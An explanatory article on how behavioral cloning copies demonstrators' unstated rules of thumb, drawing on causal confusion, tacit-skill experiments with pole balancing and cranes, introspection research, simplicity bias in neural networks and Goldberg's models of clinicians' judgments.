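# How imitation learning inherits demonstrators' unstated rules of thumb

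## What does imitation learning copy?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from recordings of another agent, called the demonstrator (many papers write "expert"). The demonstrator is usually a person, such as a driver or an operator guiding a robot arm, but it can also be a machine. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes engineers who run a sophisticated but slow controller offline, store the commands it computes, and train a neural network to reproduce them, because the network usually runs much faster.

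The system learns a policy, which is a function that takes what an agent observes and returns an action. For a car, the observation might be a camera image and the action a steering angle and a brake pressure. The most direct way to learn a policy from recordings is behavioral cloning, which treats the task as ordinary supervised learning. The system predicts an action from each observation, and the training procedure compares the prediction with what the demonstrator did and adjusts the system to reduce the difference. The resulting policy is called a clone. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method back to 1964.

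Engineers tend to choose demonstrations when they cannot easily write down the behavior they want. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that showing a robot a task can be easier or safer than programming it or writing an objective function for the robot to optimize. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Cloning is therefore most attractive for skills that nobody has fully written down, so there is also no written standard to check the copy against.

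### The training objective

Suppose the recordings contain *N* pairs, each made of an observation and the action the demonstrator took on seeing it. Behavioral cloning looks for the policy that minimizes the average loss over those pairs:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is the *i*-th recorded observation and $a_i$ is the demonstrator's action at that moment. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable numbers $\theta$, which in a neural network are the weights. The loss $\ell$ grows as the policy's action departs from the demonstrator's. Summing the losses and dividing by *N* gives their average, and minimizing means finding the weights that make this average as small as possible.

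The loss depends on the kind of action. For a steering angle, it can be the squared difference between the policy's angle and the demonstrator's. For a policy that returns probabilities, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. That loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a computer to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a human player. The observation was the game image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and the action was a joystick position between −1 and 1. Training minimized the squared difference between the predicted and recorded joystick positions, plus a standard penalty on large weights. The track floats in space and the kart can fall off it, but the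 loss has no term for falling, so the trained computer stays on the track only insofar as copying the player's joystick positions keeps it there.

In general, the imitation learning objective rewards agreement with the demonstrator and contains neither the demonstrator's reasons nor the goal. Some versions include a description of the task. Gao and colleagues, for example, write the policy as depending on a task condition, such as an instruction, as well as on the observation. The condition identifies which task the demonstrator was doing, but the loss still measures only whether the policy's actions match the demonstrator's, so a perfect copy of a failed attempt scores as well as one of a successful attempt. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a policy to maximize a reward computed from what happens.

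Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the demonstrator's goal from the recordings instead of copying the actions. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two approaches using a robot that must cross a city quickly, given example routes from an expert. A system that copies the expert's actions learns to turn right at a particular intersection and may fail at one the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and apply that preference to new streets. But many different rewards can explain the same behavior, so recorded actions alone do not settle what the demonstrator wanted. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal, including the expert's.

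Behavioral cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstrations are enough to infer the correct action in any state, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). People who rely on shortcuts act optimally only part of the time.

### A driver who watches brake lights

A driver might brake when the brake lights of the car ahead come on. The decision should depend on whether the gap to whatever lies ahead is closing too fast, and the lights are a proxy for that. They are easy to see, they come on as soon as the other driver presses the pedal, and in ordinary traffic a closing gap usually follows. The driver may never have put the rule into words and, if asked, might say only that they keep a safe distance.

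Braking when the car ahead's brake lights come on is a tacit rule of thumb, which is a shortcut that the demonstrator uses but does not state, and that gives the right action in most cases but not all. A case in which it gives the wrong action is an exception. For example, the car ahead may have a broken brake light and slow without any signal, or there may be no car ahead and the obstacle may be a fallen branch or a stray dog. In both cases the gap is closing, but the rule gives no reason to brake.

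Suppose an engineer records this driver and trains a clone on the recordings. In most of the recorded stops, the brake lights ahead come on and the driver brakes, so a policy that responds to the lights gets a low loss. Recordings of exceptions may not correct this policy. For example, the driver might follow a car with a broken brake light, miss the first second of its slowing, then notice the shrinking gap and brake hard. The data would pair the observations from that first second with the action "do not brake". The training objective would then penalize a clone that braked promptly, even though braking was correct, because the driver had not braked yet.

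The driver in this example uses the lights, but a clone can also come to depend on signals that the demonstrator never used. De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification, and most later researchers call it causal confusion.

### Shift, tests and corrections

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters in use. It can come from a change in environment, as when a clone trained in one city drives in another. The clone can also cause it, because its actions affect what it sees next. A clone that brakes slightly later than the driver will get closer to the car ahead than the driver did in any of the recordings, and such errors can compound.

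Ross and colleagues express the problem as a difference between two averages. Cloning minimizes the loss averaged over $d_{\pi^*}$, the distribution of situations that the demonstrator's policy $\pi^*$ leads to. The learner's performance in use depends on the loss averaged over $d_\pi$, the distribution that its own policy $\pi$ leads to. In their *Super Mario Bros.* experiment, for example, the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The recordings therefore contained no examples of what to do when standing right against one, and the clone often got stuck there.

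A **held-out test** sets some recordings aside before training, then compares the clone's predictions on them with the demonstrator's actions. The test is easy and safe to run because the clone doesn't have to control a vehicle. But its situations come from the same source as the training data, and it counts the demonstrator's action as correct, so a clone that has absorbed the brake-light rule will score well.

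A **closed-loop test** lets the clone act, so its actions determine what it sees next. The evaluator can then count outcomes such as collisions or finished tasks, but will find an exception only if the test route contains one. The two kinds of test can disagree. Gao and colleagues, reviewing a comparison of six learning algorithms on eight robot manipulation tasks, report that a low loss on validation data did not guarantee success at the task.

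An **intervention** sets one variable and leaves the rest alone to see whether the action changes. Recordings of ordinary traffic cannot easily show whether a driver responds to the brake lights of the car ahead or to the gap, because the two nearly always change together. A researcher can test either a driver or a clone by rigging the car ahead so that its brake lights come on while its speed stays constant. If the driver or clone behind still brakes, it is responding to the lights.

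Ross and colleagues proposed **DAgger**, short for "dataset aggregation", to address the shift in situations that a clone's own actions cause. The learner acts, the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the action it should have taken, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. This cycle then repeats. In the kart game, extra laps of ordinary demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and included no examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. But the labels still come from the same demonstrator, so a driver who relies on brake lights may well use them when labeling too.

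### Where developers use imitation now

Robotics is the clearest case. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the standard procedure, teleoperation, in which a person uses controls connected directly to a robot to guide it through a task such as folding a shirt, while the system records camera images and the robot's state. The model then learns to predict the next movement from the recording. Potter says the method is still widely used but expensive, and that operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which limits the quality of their demonstrations of fine handling.

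Demonstrating tasks for robots is repetitive and increasingly industrial work. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. A center in Wuhan employs 40 trainers and produces more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, according to Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026).

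Much of this data goes into vision-language-action models, robot policies that are built on a pretrained vision and language model and turn images and an instruction into movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, put the training data of one such model, π0, at about 10,000 hours, and report that newer systems add thousands of hours of video of people doing things with their own hands. The default way to adapt a model is still supervised fine-tuning on the target robot, which is cloning on a smaller, more specific set of recordings.

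These systems use much the same objective as the one above. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) train their robot model to maximize the approximate log-probability of the recorded actions, given recent observations and a prompt, which is the same as minimizing the negative-logarithm loss. Unlike in plain cloning, they add failures and the robot's own earlier attempts to the good demonstrations, and they label episodes with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. In use, they prompt the model for fast, high-quality behavior without mistakes. The labels add some information about how well an episode went, which the objective alone lacks, but they don't record why the operator moved as they did.

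Not everything current robots can do comes from imitating their operators. Kadam and Parsa describe reinforcement learning from deployment as recently practical at scale, and one such method more than doubled the throughput of a cloned policy on its hardest tasks. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, observe that the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra can control robots, although robot demonstrations were not the main way it learned to. They credit broad pretraining. They also froze a 552-billion-parameter model and trained only an attached action module. With 10 demonstrations per task, this system succeeded 87.8% of the time on one simulated benchmark, compared with 85.6% for a 2-billion-parameter model with 50 demonstrations per task. Larger pretrained models seem to need fewer demonstrations, though the action module still learned by matching recorded movements.

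Driving suits cloning because every trip with a person at the wheel produces pairs of observations and actions. Some alternatives are hard to use because, as de Haan and colleagues point out, developers may not be able to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained learner would reach. That leaves them with the recordings they already have. Researchers still commonly use cloned driving policies to illustrate the method's failures, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites one as a best-known example of causal confusion. Kadam and Parsa list a newer navigation model, NavFoM, that covers cars, drones, wheeled robots and four-legged robots.

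Language models fit the same description if one treats the text so far as the observation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The demonstrators are then the people who wrote the text. In pretraining, as Potter explains, developers feed the model part of an existing chunk of text and have it predict what comes next, so one chunk yields many training examples. Supervised fine-tuning continues with a much smaller set of example requests and answers, written by people or another model. The loss again measures how much probability the model gives to the demonstrator's next token. Developers commonly add reinforcement learning afterwards, so a finished chatbot is only partly a clone of its demonstrators.

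## Why can skilled people not state the rules they follow?

A driver who brakes in response to brake lights may sincerely say that they keep a safe distance. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished more generally between "knowing how" to do something and "knowing that" something is true. He argued that skill cannot consist of consulting statements. If acting well always required considering a rule first, then choosing a suitable rule and applying it well would require considering another rule, and so on without end. People must therefore be able to do some things well without consulting a rule.

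Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made a similar point when he said that "we can know more than we can tell". He called such knowledge tacit, and one of his examples is cycling. A cyclist who begins to tip to the left steers to the left, and riding along that curve brings the bicycle upright again. For a given tilt, the curvature needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the cyclist needs a quarter of the curvature. Most cyclists steer roughly this way without knowing the formula, and memorizing it does not teach anyone to ride.

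### Recording operators instead of interviewing them

Researchers developed behavioral cloning in the 1990s to build automatic controllers for machines such as aircraft and cranes. Traditional control theory needs a mathematical model of the machine, and nobody had a good enough model of some machines that skilled people could operate. *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) explains that engineers could not simply ask those people for their rules because people perform many control skills without thinking and have no conscious knowledge of how they do it. The researchers instead recorded operators and trained clones on the recordings. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes cloning as an attempt to avoid questioning experts about their behavior.

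Operators can still describe much of what they do. Sammut notes that a Boeing 747 responds slowly enough for its pilot to plan consciously, while a fighter pilot often has to act faster than conscious thought allows. Even operators of fast machines usually know which goals and subgoals they are pursuing. Bain and Sammut describe a method that used this knowledge. An expert rated, from 0 to 1, how directly each control affected each goal, and a program worked out control plans from the ratings. The method successfully controlled a simulated steel rolling mill.

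Recordings can also omit what a skilled person is responding to. In a flight simulator project that Sammut helped run, three people each flew the same route 30 times while the computer logged their control movements and the state of the aircraft, but not what prompted each movement. Pilots take at least a second to react to something sudden, and they often prepare a response before the event, so Sammut says there is no way to know which stimulus prompted an action. The researchers had to estimate a delay and pair each action with the aircraft's state that much earlier.

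### Balancing a pole without knowing it

*Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) reports an experiment in which people tried to write down a skill they had just learned. Eight students learned to control a simulated cart on a track, with a pole hinged to it that falls over unless the cart moves to keep it up. They did not know what they were controlling. They saw only four bars, labeled A to D, which showed the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. Their only control switched a force of fixed size between left and right.

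The cart started two meters from the center of the track, and the students had to bring it to the center and keep it near there for two seconds. A trial failed if the cart went more than 2.4 meters from the center, if the pole tilted more than 45 degrees, or if 15 seconds of simulated time ran out. The simulator ran at an eighth of normal speed to make the task easier, and each student had 150 trials.

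Bratko then asked two students who had succeeded at least once to turn their skill into a program that took the four values and returned the force. They examined their strategies, wrote programs of about 30 lines, and tested them on the simulator. In about a week they wrote many versions, but none completed the task. The last one moved the cart to the center, but the pole fell when the program applied force to slow the cart.

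A much shorter program does work. Control theory gives a rule that fits on one line:

$$F = k_1 x + k_2 \dot{x} + k_3 \theta + k_4 \dot{\theta}$$

Here $x$ is the cart's position, $\dot{x}$ its velocity, $\theta$ the pole's angle and $\dot{\theta}$ its angular velocity, and the four $k$s are fixed numbers. The controller pushes right when $F$ is positive and left when it is negative. Recomputing $F$ about 50 times a second is enough to complete the task.

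The students gave two reasons for their failure. Some of their decisions were reflexes that they were probably not aware of. They also knew they had relied on how long a bar had been moving in the same direction, but the program could use only the current values. The task was still possible under that limit, since the one-line rule also uses only current values, but the limit may have made it impossible for the students to write down their own method. With only two people writing programs, the experiment can't show how much each reason mattered.

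Later one of the two, Andrej Zalar, cloned his own skill with a machine learning program. He recorded two new runs, one from each side of the track, and used the first ten seconds of each. By then he knew that the system was a pole and cart and could see it as an animation, and he tried to perform cleanly, as if for a learner. The handwritten programs and the clones were therefore based on slightly different skills. Zalar obtained several controllers that completed the task, most much shorter than his handwritten programs.

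But the clone that Bratko examined closely balanced the pole differently from Zalar. Zalar usually kept pushing in one direction through five to eight chances to switch. The clone switched at almost every chance, about five times as often as Zalar, and its movements looked more like the one-line rule's than like his. Its formulas used the exact values of the four variables at a single instant. Bratko argues that a person cannot read such values precisely or do arithmetic on them while acting, and must rely on things that are easy to see, such as which way the pole leans, which way it is turning and what has just happened.

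Bratko tried to recover a rule of that kind from the same recordings. He reduced each value to positive, zero or negative, added the direction of the previous push, and trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests. The resulting strategy was roughly to keep pushing left while the pole turns left and as it swings back, until it is upright or nearly so. The same rule applies on the other side, with left and right swapped. The pole then rocks back and forth, and the operator can make the cart drift toward the center by switching slightly earlier on one side than on the other.

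A controller built on this strategy moved much as Zalar had, and it still worked when Bratko changed the starting position or the properties of the cart and pole. Bratko calls it a likely correct reconstruction of Zalar's skill. The evidence is mainly that the controller moves like Zalar, but Bratko partly tuned it to do so. He chose the switching points by comparing its movements with Zalar's, and found by trial and error when the cart should drift.

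The students could do the task but couldn't write down how they did it, even with a simulator to test every attempt. A clone could also do the task without using its demonstrator's method.

### What crane operators said and what they did

Urbančič and Bratko studied a harder task, moving a container with a crane. The load hangs from a trolley on a rope and swings whenever the trolley speeds up or slows down. Beginners wait for the swinging to die away. An experienced operator, as Sammut describes it, slows the trolley so that the load overtakes it, then speeds up to catch the load just above its target.

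In one experiment, six volunteers learned on a simulator that showed a picture of the crane. Six others saw only bars and did not know they were operating a crane, but they did just as well. Sammut takes this to mean that a mental model of the crane gave no advantage, as one would expect if operators decide too quickly to reason about one. With only six people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

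The researchers also asked operators to describe their skill, either to teach a beginner or to have it translated into a program. According to Bratko, programs based on these descriptions never worked, because the operators did not know exactly what they were doing. One operator gave exact forces but described the timing in phrases such as "a little before the next minimum". Urbančič (2001), in *Learning and understanding human skill*, adds that people's descriptions of a skilled task are incomplete and inaccurate and can conflict with recordings of their performance, though she does not say how often.

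An explanation that contradicts the recordings matters more for imitation learning than one that is incomplete. An engineer can see that "a little before" needs a number. But if a demonstrator confidently describes a rule they don't use, the engineer gets no such warning and may check the clone against the wrong rule.

The descriptions were still useful to other people. Urbančič had six volunteers practice for 200 trials on the version with bars, then brought them together to compare strategies before 50 more trials. Two improved significantly. One of them cut his best time from 75.64 to 56.84 seconds and credited the improvement to a single number he had not known before. Another volunteer, who had not settled on a consistent strategy, did not improve and said that mixing other people's instructions with her own way of working confused her.

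Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, a Slovene article on cloning with machine learning, compared crane operators' instructions with clones made from recordings of the operators. They concluded that the instructions were not enough to control the crane automatically but could help set up the learning, for example by suggesting which variables to use. The clone could then supply numbers that the operators judged only by feel.

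Once someone has recovered such a rule, it can be easy to state. In *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, Suc and Bratko (1999) used a recording of the fastest operator in the earlier study and found that the operator moved the trolley faster as the rope's angle increased and slower as the angle decreased, which damps the swing. This rule and the pole-balancing strategy are both short, so length does not explain why the operators failed to state them.

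### When people explain their own reasons

Operating a crane is largely a matter of movement and timing, but people can also fail to explain their judgments and choices, which feel more deliberate. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews earlier experiments on this and reports several new ones. In one experiment, 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had any effect.

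In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and were then asked to name things, such as a detergent. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, learning the words raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

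Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to hang a weight on one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier brushed against a cord and set it moving, as if by accident, and most found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said the moving cord had helped. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

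Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an outsider would, rather than looking up what happened in their minds. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a job application in which they varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments.

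The women's reports closely matched the measured effects for ratings of intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlations for liking, sympathy and flexibility were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. The outsiders did about as well as the women on every rating, and reached 0.98 on intelligence. On this view, a correct report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Critics later reanalyzed the data and argued that the women had some access to their own reasons.

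Nisbett and Wilson state several limits of their work. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some participants may have been right that another factor mattered more, and some may have denied an influence because it sounded silly. They expect reports to be accurate when the real influence is a noticeable and plausible cause and there are few other plausible causes. As evidence that people can sometimes report their influences correctly, they cite studies in which experts such as stockbrokers stated how heavily they weighed each piece of information. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it is perhaps the most cited article in recent research on consciousness but they knew of no experimental program that continued its work.

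Ericsson and Simon (1980) gave the main reply in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argue that people can reliably report what they are attending to if they do so at the time or very soon afterwards. They attribute many of the errors to asking about things that people never attended to, or asking too late, so that people have to infer an answer. They also point out that in Maier's experiment, everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint, while those who left it out described the solution as arriving all at once. Other researchers had mostly passed over this detail.

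The two accounts disagree about deliberate thinking, but they largely agree about practiced skill. Ericsson and Simon expect people to leave out immediate recognition, the detailed steps of perception and movement, and anything that repetition has made automatic when they describe their thinking. They cite an experiment in which people learned pairs of words with the help of linking words from earlier lists. Most people reported using at least one of the links, but a group that practiced for ten extra trials reported them significantly less often. Practice can therefore make a step harder to report even though the person still benefits from having learned it.

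On either account, a driver is unlikely to report braking at brake lights, because it combines recognition, movement and years of repetition. Asking the driver to talk while driving may not solve the problem. Ericsson and Simon expect thinking aloud to leave thought processes unchanged unless the instructions call for information that the person would not otherwise attend to. A driver told to name what prompts each press of the pedal might watch the road differently, and the recordings would then show a different way of driving. Asking demonstrators which features matter should work better for slow decisions, such as choosing a route, than for split-second ones.

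### Why the rule usually works

People can rely on a rule for years without ever stating it because it usually works where they learned it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that a simple rule can be accurate when it fits the structure of its environment, even though it ignores most of the available information. He calls this fit ecological rationality. The same rule can do badly in an environment with a different structure.

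Gigerenzer's best-known example is how a player catches a high ball. He describes a simple method, the gaze heuristic, in which the player looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. The player doesn't need to estimate the ball's speed, direction and spin, allow for the wind, or work out where the ball will land. Players who use this method often can't describe it.

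A little geometry shows why it works. Let $h$ be the height of the ball above the player's eyes, $d$ the horizontal distance from the player to the point directly below the ball, and $\alpha$ the angle of gaze above the horizontal. Then

$$d = \frac{h}{\tan \alpha}$$

If the player keeps $\alpha$ constant, $d$ shrinks in proportion to $h$. When the ball reaches eye level, $h$ is zero, so $d$ is also zero and the player is where the ball comes down. The player never has to work out the landing point. Wind and spin change the ball's path, but the player corrects for them by continuing to adjust speed.

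The method works only if the ball is already high in the air and coming down. While the ball is still rising, $h$ grows, and a player who held the angle constant would have to move away from the ball and might then have to run back. Gigerenzer's modified rule for that case is to run so that the ball appears to rise at a constant rate. The player must also keep the ball in sight, be fast enough to hold the angle, and have no wall in the way. A player who cannot state the rule probably cannot list these conditions for an engineer.

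The brake-light rule has conditions too, since it works only when the danger is a vehicle ahead with working lights. Suppose these conditions hold in 99 of every 100 situations that call for braking on a driver's daily commute, but in only 60 of every 100 on a forest road at night, where the danger is more often a deer or a fallen branch. The same rule would then miss 40 times as large a share of these situations on the forest road.

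Ordinary practice also gives people little reason to examine such a rule. Urbančič observes that, through repetition, people settle on a method that works well enough and change it only when new circumstances or requirements force them to. A driver who has only commuted in heavy traffic may never have met an exception that made them notice the brake-light rule.

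## Which of the demonstrators' habits survive copying?

A clone trained on the commuter's recordings can learn patterns the driver never used, as well as the brake-light rule the driver does follow. Suppose a large billboard stands beside the stretch of road where traffic usually queues. The camera records it shortly before many of the stops, so a clone can lower its loss by braking when the billboard comes into view, even if the driver has never noticed it. The billboard is a nuisance correlate, a feature that accompanies the demonstrator's action in the data but plays no part in the demonstrator's choice.

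The driver may also respond to hidden cues, which are information the demonstrator acts on but the learner cannot observe. For example, a driver slows down on hearing a siren, but a camera does not record sound. The siren may still have visible effects, such as other cars pulling over, and a clone may learn to slow down when they do.

| What the clone absorbs | Example | Did it cause the driver's action? | What a method that recovers the exact causes does |
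|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit rule of thumb | Brake when the lights ahead come on | Yes | Keeps it |
| Nuisance correlate | Brake when the billboard appears | No | Removes it |
| Visible trace of a hidden cue | Slow down when other cars pull over | No, the siren did | Removes it, but cannot supply the siren |

### A perfect copy keeps the rule

Many remedies for causal confusion try to find which parts of the observation caused the demonstrator's actions, so that the clone depends only on those. If a driver responds only to brake lights, a method that did this perfectly would keep the lights and remove a billboard, because changing the lights would change what the driver does and changing the billboard would not.

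The same method would also teach the clone to ignore the gap to the car ahead. This driver does nothing if the gap shrinks while the brake lights ahead stay off, so the gap doesn't cause the driver's braking, even though it is the reason braking is right. Behind a car with a broken brake light, a perfect causal copy would therefore be as dangerous as the driver. Most real drivers probably respond to the gap as well, and a perfect copy of them would respond to both the gap and the lights, but no better than they do.

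The word "shortcut" can hide this problem. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut causally, as any feature whose correlation with the label is not causal and which therefore becomes unreliable when the process that generates the data changes. The billboard is a shortcut whether the label is the driver's action or the right action. The brake lights are a shortcut only if the label is the right action, and behavioral cloning has only the driver's action as a label.

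### A clone that is right 98% of the time

Suppose an engineer trains a clone on 10,000 decisions from a commute, and the brake-light rule gives the right action in 9,800 of them. The other 200 are exceptions of 20 kinds, such as broken brake lights, fallen branches and dogs. Assume for now that the driver noticed every exception in time and acted correctly.

The training data then contain about ten examples of each kind of exception. A clone that learns only the brake-light rule will agree with the driver on 98% of held-out decisions, since 2% of those are exceptions too. Learning to handle fallen branches would raise its agreement rate by 0.1 percentage points. Fallen branches would appear about twice in a held-out test of 2,000 decisions, so the engineer could easily miss whether the clone handles them.

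Suppose the engineer uses this clone on forest roads, where exceptions make up 30% of decisions. It will be wrong 30% of the time, 15 times its error rate in the held-out test.

More recordings may or may not help, depending on how the exceptions appear in them:

- **Shown but rare.** With ten times as many recordings, the clone would train on about 100 examples of each kind of exception, which might be enough to learn from.
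- **Never shown.** If no deer ever crosses the commuter's route, ten times as many commutes will still contain no deer. The held-out test gives no warning either, because its recordings contain none.
- **Shown with the demonstrator's own mistake.** If the driver followed the rule in all 200 exceptions, the recorded actions are wrong and more recordings add more wrong examples. A clone that follows the rule would score 100% on the held-out test, and a clone that always acted correctly would score 98%.

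### Why training favors simple rules

A large neural network could in principle learn the brake-light rule and all 20 kinds of exception. But training tends to find simple patterns and stay with them, which researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Color alone is enough except for polar bears, while shape works almost every time but requires a more complex classifier.

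Researchers tested neural networks' tendency to rely on the simplest predictive feature, using artificial data in which each example was a list of 50 numbers and belonged to one of two classes. One number separated the classes with a single cutoff, but was right only 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 separated them perfectly, but needed six cutoffs because the classes alternated across seven bands of values. Networks trained on these data classified about 95% of new examples correctly. When the researchers shuffled the simple number among the examples, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. When they removed it and retrained the networks, accuracy reached 100%.

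So the networks could learn the complex features, but did not use them when a simple feature was nearly good enough. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training examples, which is higher than the simple number alone allows. They had probably memorized many of the exceptions without learning the features that explain them. A clone might likewise reproduce the driver's response to each fallen branch in the recordings and still fail to respond correctly to a new one.

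Shah and colleagues also joined images of handwritten digits to photos of cars and trucks, and found that networks' predictions depended only on the digits. Later work suggests that the bias is less absolute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the most important components inside networks on the same task and found that they do pick up the photos. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changed the activation function, a small nonlinear step inside each unit of a network, and could make networks rely more on either the digits or the photos. The preference also appears outside such constructed pairs. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks classifying textures rely on a few coarse patterns even though the many fine patterns predict better.

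The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data. The description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections needed where the model predicts badly:

$$\text{total length} = L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model $p$, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that the model's imperfect predictions cost. A more complex model pays for itself once there are enough examples:

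$$N > \frac{L(p_{\text{complex}}) - L(p_{\text{simple}})}{D(p_{\text{simple}}) - D(p_{\text{complex}})}$$

In the invented commute, suppose the clone assigns 98% probability to the action the brake-light rule prescribes. In an exception, it assigns only 2% to what the driver did, so encoding that action takes log₂(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits. Ten fallen branches add about 56 bits. If describing how to recognize a fallen branch takes 200 bits, leaving the description out gives a shorter total. Including it shortens the total at about 36 fallen branches, or 36,000 recorded decisions.

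Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into low and high. The digit's color was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. With more training data, networks switched from color to shape. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of .976 across all the settings tried, although the theory predicts a sudden switch and the networks switched gradually.

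More data also led the networks to rely on small watermarks instead of shape, because the watermarks revealed which source some images came from. A larger set of driving recordings could likewise teach a clone to rely on subtler irrelevant correlations. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn. If so, a clone built on a large pretrained model might need far fewer examples of fallen branches.

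Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, varied how reliable artificial features were and how hard they were to learn. With two features to choose from, networks used the better one in every setting once they had 80,000 examples. With five features, each more reliable and harder to learn than the last, no network came close to 100%. A rule with 20 kinds of exception may be closer to the five-feature case. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) found that when inputs are noisy, the bias of transformers, the networks behind most language models, can prevent them from learning the true function.

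These are classification experiments, mostly on artificial data, and none of them cloned a person's tacit rule. They make it likely that a clone will learn a simple rule before its exceptions, but a rule that is simple for a person may not be simple for a network. Brake lights are probably simple for both, because they show up as a patch of red in a single image, while judging a closing gap means comparing several images.

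### Copying removes random error

A simple copy also leaves out some of the demonstrator's mistakes. People may judge the same case differently when they are tired or distracted. A clone that always gives the same answer to the same case cannot reproduce that inconsistency.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) measured the effect with clinical psychologists. Each of 29 psychologists had rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 psychiatric patients seemed from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to predict that psychologist's ratings. This is behavioral cloning with a very simple policy, since he fitted the weights to the psychologist's ratings and not to the patients' diagnoses. He then checked how well the ratings and the models matched the diagnoses.

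| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | .28 |
| Model of that psychologist | .31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | .46 |

For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person it copied. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate than its psychologist in 72% of comparisons, so the advantage did not come only from testing the models on the profiles used to build them.

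An equation shows where the gain comes from. The difference Δ between the model's correlation with the diagnoses and the psychologist's is

$$\Delta = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$R_e$ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, and $R_s$ is how well the formula that models the psychologist predicts the psychologist's ratings. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it measures how well the psychologist weighs the scores. $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. If $C$ is positive, the psychologist is picking up something real that a weighted sum misses.

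For the typical psychologist, $G$ is .68, $R_e$ is .46, $1-R_s$ is .23 and $C$ is .08, and the square roots are .89 and .64. This gives

$$\Delta \approx (.68 \times .46 \times .23) - (.08 \times .89 \times .64) \approx .072 - .046 = .026$$

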